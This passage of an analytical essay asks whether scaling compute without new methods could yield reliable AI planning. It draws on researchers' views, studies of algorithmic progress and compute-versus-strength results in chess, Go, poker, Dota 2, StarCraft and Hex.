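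A *value function* estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows that something went wrong without playing the game to the end. Likewise, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and concludes that it is hopeless could immediately learn to avoid the decision that led there. Patel objected that the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had found this hard, because reasoning can take so many paths and the model often recovers from a wrong idea. Sutskever replied that it might be difficult but was "nothing deep learning can't do".

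He thinks people have an excellent value function and that emotions may be part of it. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A teenager learning to drive also senses immediately how badly it is going, and can drive after about ten hours.

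However, Sutskever says that anything a model can learn with a value function it can also learn without one, "just more slowly". If good value functions made training 100 times more efficient, a lab with 100 times the compute could get the same results without them. Lacking them therefore can't rule out success without new methods, although it may make that success too expensive for anyone to pursue.

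Sutskever doesn't think the present recipe will fix poor generalisation at any realistic scale. He says he has ideas about the principle he thinks is missing but won't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't judge them. His evidence that such a principle exists is that people learn so well. But he allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case a difference in compute could explain some of the gap between people and models.

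### A model to plan in, and a check on the plan

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the missing part is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what each possible action would lead to. In the truck puzzle, a programmer writes down what happens when the driver loads a package. LeCun wants machines to learn such consequences themselves, largely by watching the world, and then search for actions with good predicted outcomes. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out this design, in which the model would predict in abstract terms and leave out irrelevant detail such as the movement of leaves on a tree. LeCun also argues that small errors multiply as a language model's output gets longer, which would hurt long plans most.

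The design also needs *hierarchical planning*, which means planning in broad stages and then filling in each stage. A driver first decides to go to city A, load the package and return, and leaves each turn of the steering wheel for later. Suppose the trip takes 1,000 small movements with three choices at each. Searching the whole trip at once means considering 3¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 478 digits. If a planner can first divide the trip into 100 stages with known endpoints, each stage has ten movements and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, or about 5.9 million for the whole trip. No increase in compute could replace this kind of saving, but it depends on finding good stages. Current language models do divide tasks into stages when they write out a plan, though it is unclear how reliably they do it in unfamiliar settings.

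LeCun's case against learning from text is that people seldom write down what everyone already knows. The 2025 panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) makes a similar argument in its chapter on AI with a physical body. It goes further than LeCun in arguing that passively watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act either. An agent that acts can test its beliefs about causes and revise them. Still, the chapter says that having a body isn't strictly necessary for this, and it reports no fundamental obstacle so far to machines with human-level practical skill.

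In a 2022 podcast, LeCun predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answer such questions easily. In the Epoch AI podcast with Barnett, Erdil agrees that models were getting better at LeCun's questions about moving objects, and concludes that answering them was not the decisive obstacle. A model can correctly describe what would happen to the object and still plan badly when it has to use that knowledge over many steps.

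Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thinks language models shouldn't be trusted to plan alone. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes them as doing approximate retrieval. A model that has read many delivery plans can assemble a new one that resembles them, but nothing ensures that each action will be possible when its turn comes. The plan might call for loading the package before the truck arrives. He also thinks models are poor judges of their own plans, because judging a plan would take the same reasoning they lacked when writing it.

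Kambhampati proposes that the model suggest plans and a separate program check them. The checker runs through the actions one at a time, reports the first one that breaks a rule, and sends the plan back for another attempt. A reliable checker makes extra compute far more useful. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct plan. A hundred attempts give a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of at least one correct plan, and 1,000 attempts give 63%. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 1,000 plans was correct. More attempts don't help if the model never produces a correct plan. Somebody also has to write down the rules for the checker, which is easy for delivering packages by truck and very hard for running a company.

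His claim about guarantees still stands. According to AAAI's chapter on reasoning, which Kambhampati co-chaired, language models offer only "plausible" reasoning, and more work is needed to ensure it is correct. But robust planning doesn't require a proof that every plan will work. People also find reasoning with guarantees hard, as the same chapter notes, yet many plan well enough to run hospitals and airlines. His claim about ability fitted the models of 2023 well, but it has become much harder to defend since reasoning models improved on formal planning tests.

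### Why ordinary competence may be harder than mathematics

Erdil's case relies on Moravec's paradox and on his idea that machines will have most trouble with abilities that vary little between people, because evolution has probably optimised those. Barnett's example is assembling IKEA furniture, which most adults can do and hardly anyone does brilliantly. We are impressed when a machine proves a new theorem because few people can, but that rarity suggests that evolution never optimised people for it.

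The record up to early 2025 fitted this well. In about five years, models had gone from being worse than almost any human programmer to competing with the best in programming contests. Yet Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, an early cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, even though it had read many walkthroughs and could have told a stuck player what to do. Erdil and Barnett were both puzzled by this gap between stating the right move and making it. Barnett had seen the same thing when he asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to do routine errands and it kept returning to the same pages.

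People might be equally good at something for other reasons, though. Almost every adult can learn to drive, which evolution never selected for. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain the vision and movement that driving depends on, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. If Erdil is right, more compute has to make up for a very long evolutionary search that had the advantage of real-world experience, whereas if Sutskever is right, a better learning method exists and could make much of that compute unnecessary.

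Erdil supports his view with two small puzzles that he credits to Colin Fraser, who posts online about the limits of language models. In both, the model works at a command line where each command costs $1, and the goal is to finish with as much money as possible.

In one puzzle, there are ten files numbered 1 to 10, and opening each one costs $1. One contains a password and the rest are empty. The model is also given the rule that if it opens a file and finds it empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. If the password were in file 4, file 5 would be empty, so by the rule file 4 would be empty too, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes every file except the last, so the password must be in file 10, and finding it costs $1. A model that opened files at random until it found the password would pay $5.50 on average. If it used the rule to skip lower-numbered files after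 each miss but didn't work out that the password must be in file 10, it would pay $2.93 on average. Erdil says that even reasoning models opened files at random.

The other is the puzzle with the $3 prize from the previous section, in which the password is equally likely to be in any of the ten files. The exact average number of files to open is (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5. At $1 per file, searching until the password turns up costs $5.50 on average, a loss of $2.50. Opening just one file also loses money on average, because a one-in-ten chance of $3 is worth 30 cents.

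The right decision changes if the model has already made the mistake of starting. After five empty files, the $5 is already spent, and finding the password among the remaining five takes three more looks on average, so carrying on breaks even. After six empty files, it takes 2.5 more looks on average, and carrying on earns an average of 50 cents. A good planner would refuse to start, but would keep going if it were already more than halfway through. The problem is a fair small example of robust planning because the right plan depends on where the planner is now.

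The two puzzles bothered Erdil because neither needs a long memory or much computation. They are now poor tests, because they have been public since at least early 2025 and a 2026 model that solves them may have seen them or something like them. Erdil expected developers to fix failures on any particular puzzle that someone pointed out. He said models had kept solving old puzzles while failing new ones that were no harder for a person, and he couldn't extrapolate from this to a date when the failures would stop. Barnett thought this understated the progress, because models kept beating broad tests as well as narrow ones.

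Erdil said in that 2025 conversation that a clear and rapid trend on a test of agency would change his mind, especially if models became good at Pokémon games that have no walkthrough. He didn't expect "GPT 6 or 7 or 8" to solve the problem through scale alone. He was too cautious in November 2023, when he expected models to take about twice as long as they did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But that forecast was about mathematics, where his version of Moravec's paradox would imply fast progress.

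### What AI researchers said in 2025

Many academics were sceptical too. When AAAI surveyed its community for its March 2025 panel report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report also names long-term planning as a weakness of current systems, along with an inability to keep learning and the lack of a human-like memory for events.

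The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Academics who have spent their careers on other methods may also be more inclined to think those methods necessary. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would need to come from symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic that produced classical planners.

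The survey question is also an imprecise measure of views on planning. AGI is harder to achieve than good planning, so someone could expect scaling to produce good planners and still answer "very unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" doesn't specify whether a new training recipe counts as scaling, and the answers predate nearly all the mathematical results of 2026. The survey is decent evidence that most academic researchers in early 2025 thought something was missing, but weak evidence about whether they were right.

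People who said in 2023, when GPT-4 came out, that something was still missing from the methods turned out to have a point. _AGI, ASI, A*I_, a blog post from January 2026, points out that reasoning models and tool use both came later, and asks where AI would be if everyone had decided that nothing more was needed. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks AGI may need "one or two big innovations" and describes his lab's effort as half scaling and half innovation.

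## The view that compute pays off by making new methods work

A third view is that scaling and innovation are hard to separate, though Hassabis's remark treats them as separate halves of a lab's work. Researchers need compute to find new methods, and some methods are barely worth using without a lot of it. Erdil expects agency to arrive this way, much as reasoning did. He expects researchers with more compute to find something new to do with it, then put far more resources into whatever works. He doesn't think training a larger GPT will be enough, and he expects pre-training to become one stage of a long pipeline whose later stages keep growing.

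One of his examples is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. LSTMs were very popular in 2014, but the Transformer, a 2017 design that processes a whole passage in parallel, has replaced them almost entirely. Barnett points out that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect LSTMs to do so much worse, and could hardly have found this out without experiments. Erdil doubts that even a hundred times as many researchers could have worked out the Transformer in 2010, because more thinking would not have given them more experimental results.

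Erdil conceded that this is "a very abstract and vague roadmap". Barnett replied that it amounts to a "scaling hypothesis 2.0", in which compute also drives the advances that people usually credit to talented researchers. Erdil agreed and also mentioned synthetic data, which takes a lot of compute to generate.

The broader hypothesis and the original attribute progress to the same cause, but they lead to quite different forecasts. Someone who trusts in larger versions of today's models can test several sizes, extrapolate the trend and estimate when planning should become reliable. There is no such trend to extrapolate for a method that nobody has found yet. Erdil instead relies on a rough guess about how much useful computation evolution needed, which is compatible with success by 2030 but also with a wait of several decades.

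The two hypotheses also imply different uses of the compute. A single run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods would test the original hypothesis. Someone who believes in new methods would rather have 100,000 experiments of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, spread over several years so that researchers could use each round of results to decide what to try next.

Erdil may have been too cautious because he had no trend to extend. According to a later comment on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion he took part in, progress has been substantially faster than in his median scenario.

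### Measuring a better method in compute

Researchers compare better methods with extra hardware by measuring both in terms of compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method needs to reach the same result. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3. A lab that adopts the new method and also uses ten times as much compute has increased its *effective compute* 30-fold.

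Estimates of how fast these gains accumulate vary widely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in February 2026 that better methods and data together reduce the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives a higher figure, based on tracking the least compute any model needed to reach each level of ability.

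On its recent trend, training compute grows a thousandfold in 4.3 years. If better methods and data brought a tenfold gain each year, that gain would compound to a factor of 20,000 over the same period, and holding methods and data fixed would exclude more progress than the added compute provides. If the gain were twofold a year, it would compound to only a factor of 20.

It is even less clear how much a given increase in effective compute improves ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests roughly one standard deviation of human ability for each factor of ten. The estimate is based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's exam results, and on o1-preview, o1 and o3's results in programming and mathematics contests. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take a model from the level of the median person to that of about the best person in 740. But the essay describes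 itself as unusually speculative, and models improve fastest on tasks like exams and contests.

The gain from a better method can depend on how much compute a developer uses, but all these calculations treat the two as independent factors. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a method worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is 500^(1/10) = 1.86. A lab that tested the method at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then measure a gain of about 13. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the gain would be about 6,450 with no change to the method.

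The gain from a new method grows with compute when loss falls faster under that method than under the old one. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text helped small runs but harmed sufficiently large ones.

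Some methods may not work at all below a certain scale. In reinforcement learning, a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. Suppose a small model completes a planning task once in 100,000 attempts and a large model once in 100. If each makes 1,000 attempts, the small model has a 1% chance of succeeding even once, while the large one is almost certain to. The same algorithm would therefore look promising only on the large model. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale in this way, though it finds no conclusive evidence.

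### How much of past progress depended on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, draws on 230 language models and estimates that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tries to identify which changes produced this gain.

They first took a small Transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, cut it by a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

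They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, and found that the gap between them widened quickly with scale. At the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a factor of 77. To get from the first loss to the second, a Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute, given the rate of improvement they measured, and an LSTM needs about 100 times as much. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017 components and one with modern components improved at almost the same rate.

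The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020, OpenAI recommended favouring larger networks. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice loses more efficiency as scale increases. The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

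| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might give a gain of only about a factor of 20, less than the 32 that Moore's law would give over ten years.

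These results also make the term "rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous, because the rate depends on the baseline. Take a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant twofold gain. The models' gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

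The numbers in the table are extrapolated far beyond these experiments. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extended their lines by five orders of magnitude or more. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, about twice as high. The share from changes that depend on scale was close to 90% in that version too, so it seems more robust than the total.

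Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale one up. They also didn't vary the training data, which Patel and Han found mattered more than model recipes, at least in small training runs. Ho thinks data and scale both played a large part. He points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

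However, the table may understate how much depends on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture of experts, which found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain rose with compute. Mixture of experts, the largest item under "everything else", may therefore belong with the changes that depend on scale.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) describes a smaller study by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team took a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and added three improvements that help at any scale: layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention. Together these gave a gain of about 3.5, compared with 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. The Transformer figure comes from earlier research, and the team tested only one size of model.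 Its experiments therefore show that the three improvements give a small gain, but do not show that the Transformer's larger gain grows with compute.

### Whether finding a method takes the same compute

Erdil's view needs more than this, because a method can be useful mainly at large scale and still be easy to discover at small scale. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the LessWrong version of Josephson's article, makes this objection. Researchers found the Transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention (a way to save memory) in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly what one H100 chip can do in an hour, and about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run. The commenter argues that what matters is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict which methods will work at large scale.

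Josephson reports a similar objection from Davidson, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that small experiments have become much larger. One at a leading lab may use hundreds of H100s, more than most outside researchers could have hoped to use a few years ago.

The LSTM comparison favours the commenter. Gundlach and colleagues could see from runs billions of times smaller than Grok 4's that the Transformer was improving faster than the LSTM. They needed large runs only to confirm that the difference lasts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from a company with limited access to advanced chips, is another difficulty for Erdil's view. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek used less compute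 by adopting a mixture of experts and a new form of attention, which suggests that a shortage of compute can also push people to find better methods.

Small experiments are less helpful for a method that does nothing below some threshold of compute. A researcher who tried reinforcement learning on a model that never succeeds would see no improvement to extrapolate from. If planning needs a method like that, more compute would determine when people find it. Forethought adds that large gains are hard to miss. In 2026, a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, but researchers wouldn't need good judgement to notice a gain that large.

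More compute will allow more experiments and make some methods easier to recognise. There is weaker evidence that researchers must wait for more compute to find new methods. They could find a new planning method well before anyone has a thousand times more compute, and then Erdil would be giving compute too much credit.

### How rarely anyone has scaled fixed methods

If most gains depend on scale, "more compute with fixed methods" describes something developers have seldom tried.

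Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be about as good as a model trained with modern methods and 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A lab that had scaled LSTMs that far might well have concluded that scaling doesn't work. In 2016 it would have been right to say both that language models needed a new idea and that enormous computers would produce fluent language.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came much closer to a test of fixed methods. OpenAI made the network much larger but kept the architecture nearly the same. Scaling succeeded under the strict reading of the question, which excludes new algorithms, but the success was in language rather than planning.

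Fixed methods can still benefit from scale dependence, though. A developer who starts today already has the Transformer, and its advantage over older designs will keep growing with compute even if nobody invents anything else. Holding methods fixed rules out only the next change of that size. We can't tell from studies of pre-training loss whether planning needs such a change, because two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do.

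### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

OpenAI provided something close to a direct comparison in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5. The model was pre-trained at a larger scale than its predecessors but lacked the reinforcement learning for long reasoning that had produced o1. Erdil was disappointed that it was less impressive and more expensive to run than the smaller model he had expected. He didn't change his mind much, because he had never expected pre-training to be enough. Barnett warned against reading too much into one model.

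On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of additional pre-training, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o because of reasoning training and the longer reasoning it makes possible.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA's science questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Epoch AI attributes about half of o1's advantage to its training and the rest to letting it reason for longer, which uses more compute for every answer.

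OpenAI also favoured the new method with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI didn't expect this to happen again with GPT-6. Scores on formal planning tests also jumped between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, though the two models differ in many ways.

The comparison is seriously limited as a basis for forecasting planning, because general ability and exam questions are poor stand-ins for long practical tasks. Erdil noted in early 2025 that reasoning models such as o3 were the best at competitive programming, while Anthropic's Sonnet models did better at ordinary software engineering. A ranking on reasoning tests therefore might not hold for agents.

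The increase in compute was also too small to tell us much. Even the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used only about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 probably fell far short of a hundredfold increase. OpenAI may also have changed its data and training methods, in which case comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

The most useful test of Erdil's view would be to give GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the reasoning training that o1 received and compare how much each improved. If GPT-4.5 improved much more, its extra pre-training would have been valuable after all, but only in combination with a method that came later. If both improved equally, most of the improvement would have come from the new method, and a lab could have achieved it without the larger model.

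## What extra compute bought in games

In board games, researchers can measure how each tenfold increase in compute affects play, because a small program learns a game in hours and can then play thousands of test matches. Nobody has trained a frontier language model a dozen times to make the same measurement. Board games also require planning against an opponent who tries to thwart every plan.

Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Tests set their zero points differently, so only rating differences within one test mean much.

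### From Deep Blue to a $43 chess program

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, evaluated over 100 million positions a second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). Its programmers had designed its method of judging positions by hand. Such engines could not switch to another game "without significant human effort", according to DeepMind's AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

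AlphaZero started with only the rules. It examined about 80,000 positions a second and still beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine that examined 70 million. AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search follows those moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and shifts its effort towards the lines that turn out well. After AlphaZero plays games against itself, training adjusts the network to predict the final result and the moves the search preferred, so the next search starts from better guesses.

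Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated how much of the long-term improvement in computer chess came from compute. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2), and compute explained 88% of the variation in strength. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would correspond to 726 points. However, they credit compute with the gains from any algorithm changes that programs needed to use it, so their figure fits the looser meaning of "no algorithmic advances" better than the strict one.

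Compute explains less of the progress in a narrower comparison. The LessWrong discussion *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the Stockfish of 2013 with that of 2021, each on a good home computer of its year. The newer computer was about eight times as fast. By this estimate, compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress, and better software explains the rest.

A cleaner test is to keep the program fixed and vary only how long it searches. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, then played it against Stockfish 13 at five levels of search.

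| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The first hundred searches added 798 points, and the next thousandfold increase added 795. If no later tenfold step adds more than the last one did, another thousandfold increase would add at most 411 points. The true gains may be slightly larger, because the program ran more searches in parallel at the two highest settings, which can make each search less useful.

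Longer training had nearly stopped helping. Another 9.2 hours raised the program's average rating at 64 searches per move from 2,373.7 to 2,376.7. Braun expects a gain of hundreds of points to require changes to the training setup, and suggests larger networks, deeper search during self-play, less reuse of old games and a bigger store of positions. The first two are mostly ways of using more compute, so the plateau doesn't rule out further gains from compute. But when Braun tried a larger network, it only caught up with the smaller one in the time available.

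Renting the machines for the final run cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led up to it. *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that generating AlphaZero's training games cost millions of dollars. The two programs aren't equally strong, and chips have improved since 2017, but much of the saving came from better engineering of search and training.

### Chess without search

A program can also search in advance and store the results in a network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to rate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained transformers to predict the ratings. During a game, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted rating, without looking any further ahead.

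The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online chess games against people, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. In a tournament among programs, the network with 9 million parameters scored 2,025, the one with 136 million scored 2,259 and the one with 270 million scored 2,299. The thirtyfold increase in size therefore added 274 points, only 40 of which came from the last doubling.

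Search produced a larger gain. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1,992 to 2,470 when it could run 400 simulated continuations per move instead of only judging the position after each legal move. Search also raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, from 2,418 to 2,858. The best engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 on a widely used computer chess list in April 2026.

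The searchless program also sometimes failed to finish games it was overwhelmingly winning. Several moves got the top rating, and because the program had no memory of its earlier choices, it could keep switching between different ways of winning. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves. A program that starts afresh at every move can therefore rate single moves very well and still fail to carry out a plan.

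Ruoss and colleagues' network still depended on search, because Stockfish needed the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor to produce the ratings used to train it. The network did not fully match Stockfish, and they don't know whether a larger one would. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) improved the method by adapting the transformer to the geometry of the chessboard, and matched the earlier searchless programs with a thirtieth of the computation.

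### What search added in Go and poker

The gap between a network with search and the same network without it is even wider in Go. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo after 40 days of training, but its network without search reached 3,055. That difference of 2,130 points corresponds to an expected score of about 1 in 200,000 for the network alone against the full system. For comparison, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

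Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, almost the same rate as in chess. But compute explained only 49% of the variation in Go strength, probably because strength jumped when new methods arrived. For example, Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used 4 of Google's AI chips during play, while the older version had used 48.

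Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk that giving a poker program 20 seconds of computation on a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. By that comparison, a thousandfold increase in training would have improved the program much less than the 20 seconds did.

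However, using the 20 seconds of thought required a new search method. Chess-style search fails in poker because players can't see each other's cards. The value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent thinks you would make it with, so a program can't evaluate a position in isolation. Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, had to find a way to search part of the game without producing a strategy that opponents could exploit. Their program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Two years later, search helped their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after training that would have cost only about $150 on rented computers.

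### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five is better evidence for scaling a known method. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map for about 45 minutes. The program acted on every fourth frame, so a game took around 20,000 steps, compared with perhaps 80 moves in a chess game. It couldn't see most of what the other team was doing. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions.

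OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, with Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had published in 2017, and used no search. Over ten months and about 7 × 10²² FLOP of training, the program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against copies of itself. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2018 that they, like most of their field, had expected such long games to need fundamentally new methods, such as explicit hierarchical planning. They concluded that people had underestimated existing algorithms run at sufficient scale.

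A setting called the discount factor, γ, determined how far ahead the program looked. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full value, where γ is slightly less than 1. In the 2018 version, γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This increased the delay at which a reward counted for half its value from 46 seconds to about five minutes of play (ln 2 / 0.0003 ≈ 2,310 steps). Five minutes is long by the standards of earlier reinforcement learning, but only a ninth of a game.

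OpenAI also simplified the problem. The version that beat OG used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and banned items that would have let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts chose which items to buy, and the program was rewarded for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, so it didn't have to learn only from wins and losses. The team also kept improving the network and the training setup during training. Because of these improvements, a new agent later trained from scratch with the final setup used about a fifth of the compute and beat the original in 98% of games.

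DeepMind used recorded human games to start training AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so a program that tries them at random will almost never find a sensible long-term strategy. AlphaStar first learned to imitate fairly strong human players from 971,000 of their games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, some of which specialised in finding its weaknesses, then took it above 99.8%. The results were far worse when DeepMind left out the human games. Kokotajlo's imagined OmegaStar, which would master thousands of games by scaling up AlphaStar, might also need recorded human games for many of them.

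Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that stays coherent over thousands of steps. But each program needed an enormous amount of practice to do this in one game, and neither project tested whether the skill would carry over to another game.

### What each factor of ten bought in Hex

The most systematic study of compute and planning strength used Hex, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The rules are the same for every board size, so a researcher can make the problem harder in small, regular steps by enlarging the board.

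Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 matches for each pair. A rating of zero meant perfect play, which the existing program MoHex can achieve on boards up to 9 × 9. Training took about 500 hours in total on consumer graphics cards.

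On every board, the best achievable rating rose with training compute along the same S-shaped curve. With very little compute, the programs played at random. Above some threshold, they gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase, or 150 per doubling, until they reached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the time.

Jones gives a simple model that produces the same two-thirds win rate. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times out of three. Strength at Hex might therefore come from sampling more strategies and using the best one, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

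The curves had no sudden jumps that would suggest the network had learned a key idea. Jones could also predict results on larger boards from curves fitted to smaller ones. Both findings support extrapolating from compute, at least within one game and one method.

#### How many board sizes a thousandfold increase buys

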